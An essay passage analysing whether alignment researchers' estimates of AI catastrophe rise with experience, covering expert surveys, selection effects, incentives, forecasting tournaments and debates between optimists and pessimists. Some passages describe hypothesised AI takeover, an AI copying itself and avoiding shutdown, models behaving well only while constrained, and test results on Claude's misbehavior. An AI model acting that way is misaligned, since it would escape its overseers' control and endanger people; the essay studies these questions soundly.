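Surveys avoid this problem by including many people who are not famous. Since 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has included a question about whether the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence will be extremely bad. AI Impacts says it has kept its questions almost identical, so the answers are comparable from wave to wave. In their report on the 2023 wave, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare it with earlier ones. A separate team asked nearly the same question in 2019 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

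| Year | People who answered | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 373 | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median in 2023 was the same as in 2016, although AI had changed enormously. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell by ten percentage points. The drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in who took part is a better explanation, because in 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six research venues instead of two.

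In 2022 the same researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, they had moved that date to 2047. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in those months because AI was advancing so quickly. Most of the field noticed the same progress but didn't draw the same conclusion. If the median researcher's odds had risen sixteenfold, as Hendrycks's did between 2021 and 2023, their estimate of the risk would have gone from 5 percent to about 46 percent.

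Other answers did move toward concern, although researchers apparently did not come to think the worst outcome more likely. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority grew from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

They may have become more concerned since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differed, and the respondents may have too. A researcher could also want a slowdown while giving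 a low estimate of the risk.

### Surveys of safety specialists

The life-cycle account is about people who work on alignment, so their estimates over time are a better test of it. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30. He also asked how likely this outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40.

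In a second survey from 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett invited 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 responded. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible. The respondents spread their probability fairly evenly across the scenarios and disagreed a good deal with one another. Because these answers assume a catastrophe, they don't show how likely the researchers thought one was and can't be used as a baseline for later estimates.

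The February 2026 summit poll is the closest thing to a follow-up to Bensinger's survey. Its median was 25 percent and its mean 34 percent, both between the results for Bensinger's two questions. The specialists' typical estimate seems to have stayed about the same over the five years between the surveys, even though AI went from writing shaky paragraphs to doing much of the work of professional programmers, and many of the specialists gained five years of experience.

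This comparison is rough. Bensinger asked about losing most of the future's value because of AI, with no deadline, while the summit's organizers asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The organizers also invited a different mix of people. But if several years of alignment work usually turned moderate pessimists into extreme ones, the difference would probably show even in a rough comparison.

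The summit survey also asked where additional effort should go. Most attendees wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but on average they leaned slightly toward less work on preventing AI from taking over by itself. Only 15 percent named technical safety research as one of the three fields most in need of significantly more resources, which ranked it tenth of fourteen. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. Attendees may think alignment is hard but already gets a larger share of the available money and talent. Still, someone who had become pessimistic because of technical failures might be expected to ask for more technical research or to explain why it was hopeless.

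### A stable median can hide people who change

A median can stay at 5 percent while individual opinions change. As many people may have moved up as down, or new people may have replaced those who moved. New people could even hide the life cycle Yudkowsky describes. As a hypothetical example, suppose every researcher starts at 3 percent and adds one point a year, while the field grows so quickly that half of its members always have less than two years' experience. The median would stay at 5 percent even though every researcher was growing more pessimistic.

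In the 2023 survey, AI researchers who had been in the field longer gave slightly lower estimates, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers in general grew more pessimistic over time. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this for alignment specialists.

Only a panel survey, which asks the same people again, can show whether individual researchers have grown more pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues ran the first one on forecasts of AI progress, writing in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They could match 49 individuals' answers from both years. As a group, these researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second, though with so few people the change could be due to chance. The panel members also answered the question about extremely good and bad outcomes, but the team combined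 those answers with everyone else's in the 2019 results and did not report how each person's estimate had changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a plan to question them for three years. In summer 2025 the institute asked them how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale of technological importance where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. It repeated the question in spring 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

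Over nine months, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but about a quarter of the 264 changed their forecast by more than a full level, roughly the distance from electricity to agriculture. Fifteen percent went up by that much and 11 percent went down, so the changes mostly canceled out. If risk estimates behave the same way, many people raised or lowered theirs while the median in the other surveys stayed steady.

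The superforecasters moved further than the experts, from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half. The life-cycle account predicts this kind of convergence, since the generalists moved toward the specialists as evidence came in. But the question was about the importance of AI. New AI systems provide plenty of feedback on that, and much less on whether a future system will stay under control.

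The panel has published estimates of risk too, though so far without a second reading to compare them with. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two possible worlds:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
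|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures show how a person's estimate can rise without any news about alignment, although the event need not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that someone agrees with the medians and, for simplicity, considers only these two worlds. If she thinks the rapid one has a 25 percent chance, her estimate for 2100 is 4 percent. If a year of impressive new models raises that chance to 75 percent, her estimate doubles to 8 percent, though she thinks each world is as dangerous as before. Hinton and Bengio may have become more worried in much the same way in 2023.

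### What a better study would measure

So far, time and experience seem to have made a number of prominent researchers more worried, mainly because AI was improving quickly. They have not clearly raised the typical risk estimate among AI researchers or safety specialists. In the few cases that concern experience of alignment in particular, it seems to have made some researchers more pessimistic and others less.

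A more informative study would need to follow both people from the start of their alignment work, including those who later leave, and machine learning researchers who never do alignment work. Both groups see the same new models and political news, so if both became more worried at the same rate, alignment work would not be the cause.

The question should have a fixed event and date. People should give separate estimates of how likely powerful AI is, how likely governments are to restrict it, and how likely a catastrophe is if companies build it without restrictions. If the life-cycle account is right, the last estimate should rise over time. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks about risk separately from the speed of progress, and it could learn a lot by asking the same people again. Researchers should also record which alignment projects they have tried and abandoned, and write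 down their reasons whenever their estimates change, because people who look back years later tend to remember their reasoning as neater than it was.

The organizers would need to know how much estimates vary when nothing has changed. When Kauk repeatedly asked language models the extinction question, random variation accounted for nearly half of the variance in single answers, although the models did not differ much from one another. People's answers may vary just as much. Asking everyone twice within a few weeks would show how large a later change has to be to stand out from random variation.

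The study would also have to be large. Suppose that alignment researchers' estimates rose by five points more than the other group's over several years, and that individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points. About 140 people in each group would have to complete the study for it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues could use answers from only 14 percent of the people they wrote to. At that rate, a study would have to contact about a thousand people for each group.

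## Could selection, incentives and social surroundings produce the same pattern?

Veterans can be more pessimistic than newcomers even if experience changes nobody's estimate of the risk. If less worried researchers tend to leave the field, the average estimate will be higher among those who have stayed longer. This is a *selection effect*, a pattern that comes from who joins a group, who stays in it and whom outsiders hear from.

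Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field starts with 500 optimists who put the risk at 5 percent and 500 pessimists who put it at 40 percent, so the mean estimate is 22.5 percent. Each year 30 percent of the optimists leave, perhaps because other work seems more urgent to them, but only 10 percent of the pessimists do, and nobody changes their mind. After five years about 84 optimists (500 × 0.7⁵) and 295 pessimists (500 × 0.9⁵) remain, and the mean estimate is about 32 percent.

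If a similar group of newcomers arrived that year, a survey would show the veterans' mean estimate ten points higher than the newcomers'. The veterans would also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points against the newcomers' 17.5, because more than three quarters of them now give the same answer. The life-cycle account predicts both patterns, but here they arise without any learning. Selection can also hide a fall in individual estimates. If everyone who stayed had cut their estimate by a fifth, to 4 or 32 percent, the veterans' mean would be about 26 percent, still above the newcomers'.

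Swapping the two leaving rates lowers the veterans' mean to about 13 percent. Selection could therefore make experienced researchers look either more or less worried, depending on who leaves.

### Who joins, who stays and who speaks

Worried people are probably more likely to take up alignment work. Suppose nine in ten AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent and the tenth puts it at 40, for a mean of 8.5 percent. If the worried ones are nine times as likely to move into alignment, the new arrivals will be split evenly between the two groups. Their mean will be 22.5 percent, 14 points higher, before they have done any alignment work. The actual gap in means between the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the 2026 poll of existential risk specialists was about 20 points.

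Selection at entry explains why alignment researchers differ from other people, but it explains why veterans differ from newcomers only if the field used to attract a different kind of person, which it may have. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Benton mentions this to show that Hubinger's warnings are sincere, but it also suggests that someone who chose alignment in 2016 needed a stronger reason than someone who can now get a well-paid job in it. Early recruits may therefore have started out more worried.

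Alignment researchers who become less afraid could plausibly be more likely to leave the field, but this selection effect is poorly documented. Nobody seems to have surveyed former alignment researchers about whether they had become less afraid.

There is better evidence that selection affects which estimates people hear. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum searched 392 podcast episodes, mostly from shows about AI safety, and posted a list of striking statements about p(doom). The estimates ranged from about 10 to 99 percent. Readers objected that people who appear on such shows, or who use the term at all, tend to have high estimates. The member agreed and asked for episodes whose guests gave estimates below 5 percent or rejected the question. Half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent or less, but someone who learned about the debate from these podcasts would hardly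 know that such researchers exist.

### Which arguments get developed

Selection can also affect which arguments get developed. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) observes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. He quotes a colleague who compares this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than rebutting it, so even a fair-minded reader will find that the defenders can answer every common objection and that most critics have never heard those answers. Similarly, people who think the chance of an AI catastrophe is below one in a million will usually work on something else. The colleague suspects that their case might hold up much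 better if they had to spend years improving their objections.

The same colleague points out that a one-sided literature can still be right, since defenders of evolution built up a similar stock of replies to creationists. But the imbalance weakens the inference that a side is correct because it wins the arguments.

Sempere recommends a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell that describes how such a filter can work. Suppose the case for danger has five steps, and at each step 80 percent of the people who hear it accept it and the rest stop listening. Of 1,000 people who start, about 328 reach the end, all of them convinced. They will notice that everyone who knows the whole case believes it, and that whichever step a skeptic rejected, four out of five people who heard that step accepted it. Yet two thirds of the original 1,000 rejected one of the steps. This filter would produce a correlation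 between knowing the arguments and believing them whether or not the arguments are sound.

One commenter on Sempere's essay doubted that the imbalance still matters much, because the field is fairly old and a shortage of people looking for counterarguments does less harm when researchers are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Anyone can also read the existing arguments and judge them directly. That is a good answer for someone with the time and background to judge them, but it does not help a person who is counting how many informed people believe in the danger.

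Sempere takes AI risk seriously. He put the chance of doom at about 10 percent and mainly objected to estimates of 70 or 80 percent. He also warned that he was reacting to a worldview he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

### Pessimists leave too

The best-known departures of autumn 2026 were of people who had become too worried to stay. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and was leaving the industry. His exit makes the staff of AI companies slightly less worried on average, but it takes nobody out of alignment research, because he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

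David Robinson, who worked closer to safety, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that the company's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the systems' abilities. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

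After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Fast hiring explains part of that. But anyone comparing veterans with newcomers inside OpenAI would find few veterans to ask, and would not know what the others thought when they left.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio (2026) urged AI researchers who put safety first, in an open letter, to leave the leading companies. Suppose a company's safety team has 50 people who put the risk at 40 percent and 50 who put it at 10 percent. If 30 of the more worried ones take his advice, the team's mean falls from 25 percent to about 19 and the organizations that hire them look more pessimistic, though nobody has changed their estimate. Benton had already made such a move, from Anthropic's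 safety team to METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. A survey of Anthropic's staff would no longer include him, but a survey of the whole field still would.

Many pessimists stay in their jobs. Bengio accepts that company staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. He also quotes Coxon's description of former colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, while believing there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control.

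Others stop doing technical work but keep working on AI risk. Yudkowsky's institute, which had spent most of its history on technical research, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. A survey of technical alignment researchers would miss people who made the same choice.

Yudkowsky complains that people in AI safety pick problems on which they can appear to succeed. If he is right, selection would also leave the field with people who are too hopeful. He writes on MIRI's website that the important problems are out of reach, so the field is made up of people who were willing to work in it anyway. They can publish and get funding for work on easier problems, while working on a harder one would probably bring only failure. He adds that the field cannot tell real progress from apparent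 progress, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

He offers no data for this, and a researcher might choose a manageable problem because solving it would help. If he is right, though, alignment researchers' average estimate is too low, and surveys of them understate what people learn from the work. The life-cycle account would then fit almost any survey result. Greater worry among veterans than newcomers would be taken as a sign that veterans had learned how hard the problem is, and its absence as a sign that the people who learned this had left.

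### Pay, funding and reputation

A person who likes their job at an AI company has a motive to believe the work does not contribute to human extinction. Bengio says he gave in to a similar motive for years. He minimized his colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would find a fix, which he now calls "motivated reasoning". This testimony is unusually direct, but he gave it years later in a letter meant to persuade others that they may be doing the same, and he blames his love of the research rather than money.

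It is harder to say whether money encourages researchers to sound alarmed or reassuring. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Mills (2026), he said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering people who suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. If they are right, owning equity gives researchers a reason to sound alarmed, though the more common theory is that it gives them a reason to reassure. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticized both companies.

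Equity can also affect when people speak out. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If a researcher became alarmed in her first month but waited four years to say so, it would look to outsiders as if experience had made her more pessimistic.

Hubinger's case counts against a simple link between salary and optimism. While working at Anthropic, he publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. His estimate is already twice the median AI researcher's and covers only ten years, though he might give a higher one if he worked elsewhere.

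People who warn about AI have interests too. Safety organizations raise money and recruit staff by persuading people that the danger is large. In his letter, Bengio mentions that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to his nonprofit, LawZero, and tells the researchers he is addressing that he needs "people like you". A reader who discounts Hubinger's opinions because of his employer should discount Bengio's too, though Bengio's interests don't make him wrong about the companies.

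Reputation may matter more than funding, because it affects people whose income doesn't depend on AI. In the forum exchange with Seth Herd, a superforecaster argued that belief in high AI risk is close to the center of the identity of the *rationalist* community, a loose movement, partly inspired by Yudkowsky's writing, that tries to reason better. The superforecaster wrote that small groups with a strong sense of superiority aren't known for judging such beliefs dispassionately. Herd replied that a community which admires people for changing their minds should do better than most. The superforecaster had recently moved toward the rationalists' view while staying far below 50 percent, which is hard to explain as a wish to belong.

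These claims about how much incentives matter are conjecture, because nobody has measured how far a salary, a grant or a circle of friends moves a person's estimate. One could start by asking the same employees for their estimates twice, once under their own names and once anonymously. This could reveal views they hide from others, but it wouldn't detect self-deception.

### How many opinions are there?

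Sempere noticed, though he gives no figures, that people tend to raise their estimates after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety organizations are based. He suspects social pressure, because taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them easier to persuade, whether or not the idea is true. People who move there also hear better arguments than they would at home, and may have moved because they were already growing more worried. One commenter said the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounded so strange that weighing it properly took long thought and peers to discuss it with.

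People also defer to one another deliberately. Another commenter, who had worked at the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found the arguments of better-informed people persuasive and arrived at a middling probability, then lowered it to about 5 percent because of worries like Sempere's. The commenter warned that if outsiders routinely discount what specialists tell them, specialists have a reason to exaggerate. Someone else replied that they had not seen this happen. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent also takes account of other people's views, so anyone who counts him as one more expert in that range is counting some of those people twice.

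Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of a large group. If *n* people's errors all have the same variance, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the 59 specialists polled in February 2026 and suppose that ρ is 0.3. They would be worth about three independent opinions, and a thousand such specialists would be worth hardly more. Nobody knows the true correlation, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, but people who read the same essays and work in the same few organizations must share some mistakes.

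The formula applies equally to a machine learning department where nobody worries about extinction and a student would feel silly bringing it up. Shared errors make a group's average less reliable, but the average could be either too high or too low.

### Would people leave if the worry were mistaken?

Herd argued that if the worry were mistaken, many specialists who knew the counterarguments would be changing their minds. The forum member who had asked him for evidence answered that the same reasoning would vindicate every field of committed specialists. People who work on climate change, pandemics or the long-term welfare of animals also tend to join because they are worried and seldom leave because they have stopped worrying. The forum member also listed pronatalism, which wants people to have more children, and antinatalism, which wants them to have none. If few people leave either movement,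 their members' loyalty can't show that both are right.

Herd's test also needs more than a count of departures. In the numerical example, 416 of the 500 optimists leave within five years without changing their minds, but their departures could be mistaken for many people losing their fear.

Estimates recorded on arrival would make it possible to separate selection from learning. The difference between a group's mean when it joined and the mean of its remaining members years later is the sum of two quantities:

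- how much the people who stayed have changed their own estimates, on average
- how much higher their estimates already were, when they joined, than those of the whole group

In the example, the people who stayed have not changed their estimates, which started almost ten points higher than those of the group they joined with. Training programs for alignment researchers could easily collect starting estimates by asking every applicant for one.

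A program with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery. Everyone in the lottery would have wanted to join, so if the winners were more pessimistic than the losers two years later, selection at entry could not be the reason, provided the organizers also tracked down people who had quit. The winners might still have absorbed the opinions of the people around them. To check that, the program could seat all its fellows in the same office and randomly assign some to alignment experiments and the rest to AI policy. Both groups would have the same worried colleagues, but only those running the experiments would see firsthand how often alignment methods fail.

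## What still divides researchers who have heard each other's arguments?

The Forecasting Research Institute has organized two long exchanges of arguments between people with high and low estimates of AI risk, and the participants ended both nearly as far apart as they began. This suggests that not knowing the arguments for danger is not the only reason people give low estimates.

### Four months in a tournament

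The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other large dangers. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. They could earn bonuses for persuading others and for predicting what others would say. The table shows the two groups' final median forecasts for AI.

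| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They suspect that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, because nobody will embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

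That last result is weak evidence of bias. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, so in a group where most estimates are low, only the worried members will be far off when they guess what the others think.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI catastrophe also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear catastrophe. Learning how hard it is to align an AI gives people little reason to expect a nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably comes from general beliefs about how fragile the world is, or just from a habit of giving high or low numbers.

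Participants had less discussion than four months suggests. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51 percent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. A participant remembered having a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous usernames, who often took more than a week to give feedback. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, quote another participant who had spent so long on the rationalist forum LessWrong that they "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, and so had no explanation ready for them.

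Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' accuracy on them. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across four tests of AI ability, they had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, while the specialists had given 24.6 percent. The specialists were further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, when it was actually $7.50.

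The AI results are a reason to trust the specialists more on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether it will be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of any long-term risk.

### Eight weeks with eleven on each side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people with opposing views work together to find and test the sources of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid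 for the study, had recommended many of them.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics also read a long series of essays arguing for concern and questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

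Their definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than usual. It covered extinction, or a collapse that for a million years kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. It excluded a future in which AI ran the world and billions of people lived without any say in it.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
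| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median estimate, expressed as odds, was about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Little of even that modest narrowing came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to new AI systems, as GPT-4 had just come out. Among the skeptics, five became more worried and four became less worried, even though all had just spent weeks with the best arguments for concern that the organizers could find.

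At the end, the organizers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics and the concerned participants gave closely matching lists for both sides, so the skeptics seem to have known the case for concern. Still, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing its full force.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The best one they found for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by then that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If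 evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5 percent while Blake's hardly moves, so the gap grows to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's falls to 19.4 percent and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Combining the two participants' forecasts gives a probability of about 22 percent that evaluators will find the abilities, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

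which is one point smaller than before.

Some of the other answers bear directly on the life-cycle account. A solution to alignment by 2030 would cut the concerned group's median from over 20 percent to 2 percent, but leave the skeptics' median at 0.10 percent. The skeptics said a fall in AI investment would halve their median, so they weren't simply ignoring small changes. Their low estimates apparently did not depend on alignment being easy, so finding out that it is hard might not raise them much.

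The two groups also trusted different people. If three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6 percent and the skeptics' would not change. The skeptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters revised their views.

The two sides came closest when asked about the next thousand years. The question covered extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, and the medians were 30 and 40 percent. It had both a longer time span and a wider range of bad outcomes, so it isn't clear which brought the answers together. Both groups also gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Most of the skeptics did expect danger from AI, but they thought it would come later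 and stop short of killing nearly everyone.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised objections for 35 minutes. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

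| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people least familiar with the arguments changed their estimates the most. Before the event, estimates had no clear relationship with familiarity, but afterward less familiar people gave higher ones. Newcomers did not start out more hopeful than everyone else, although the life-cycle account would lead us to expect that.

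The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator reported the results themselves. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group could easily be chance. The rise among newcomers is less likely to be chance, but it followed a talk by a committed pessimist, and a skilled optimist might have moved the same people the other way.

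### Classifying the disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break the guests' arguments in transcripts of 493 Lex Fridman podcast episodes into separate claims. They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and had the models find the claims on which each pair conflicted. The table shows the types of claim that caused the conflicts, leaving out a small share about definitions. If every type were equally contentious, the two columns would match.

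| Type of claim | Share of root conflicts | Share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests argued about causes and the future much more than about present facts or what is desirable. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and described today's technology in similar terms. The optimists tended to see AI as something engineers design, while the pessimists tended to see it as something whose abilities emerge without anyone planning them. Field's survey found two similar clusters of belief, AI as tool and AI as agent.

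Speakers on a podcast often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated claims, but a model can be wrong about what a speaker takes for granted. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but their check did not cover how conflicts were sorted into types.

The result is evidence against one simple form of the life-cycle account, in which optimists lack facts that pessimists have, but not against Yudkowsky's version, because a researcher whose alignment methods keep failing would learn mainly about causes.

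### Does good behavior carry over to more capable systems?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will, and compare training to evolution, which favored people who left more descendants. For a long time, our ancestors' taste for sugar and sex helped them survive and have children. Then people invented sweeteners and contraceptives, and could have the pleasures without the calories or the children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to find its own equivalents of these inventions. It would behave well while its options were limited, then satisfy drives that nobody intended once it had more options.

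Quintin Pope thinks the comparison is misleading. Evolution shaped a brain that learns, and each person then acquires values from their own experience rather than from evolution directly. People came to love ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them for it. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for things they don't want it to do. Developers have far more control over this than evolution had, since they choose the examples and the rewards, and can look at the results and try again.

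The two sides therefore expect different things when a trained system meets a new situation, and researchers can test part of this disagreement now. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior fell to about zero in a test built from fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training it on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its scores on that test but not in separate audits.

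Good behavior can therefore carry over, as Pope expects, but the most obvious training method produced the narrow improvement that Yudkowsky would predict. Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in a December 2026 note on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

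Neither finding shows whether good behavior would carry over to a system able to overpower researchers, which is the case that matters most. Researchers cannot yet test this, though they can check whether good behavior carries over from one test to another.

Jan Leike takes the better behavior of newer models as a hopeful sign, while Evan Hubinger still doubts that Anthropic is on track to align superintelligence. They work on the same models and both have years of experience, so differences in knowledge probably explain little of their disagreement. They seem to disagree about how much anyone can infer about later models from the behavior of today's.

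### Will there be warnings and second chances?

LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, with defenses improving alongside it. He argues that an AI built to manipulate people will have to get past those people's own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also expects any breakthrough to spread through the industry quickly, so no one keeps a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that humanity can't recover from extinction the way a company can recover from an ordinary security failure. He argues that permanent safety would require people to write the most complex software in history without a single error, and keep it free of errors for a century or more while it rewrites itself.

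LeCun's defense works only if the protecting AIs themselves act in our interest, which brings back the previous disagreement. Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can *guarantee* safety, and that alone does not make catastrophe likely. Over a century, a 1 percent annual chance of disaster would add up to 63 percent, but a 0.01 percent annual chance would add up to only 1 percent.

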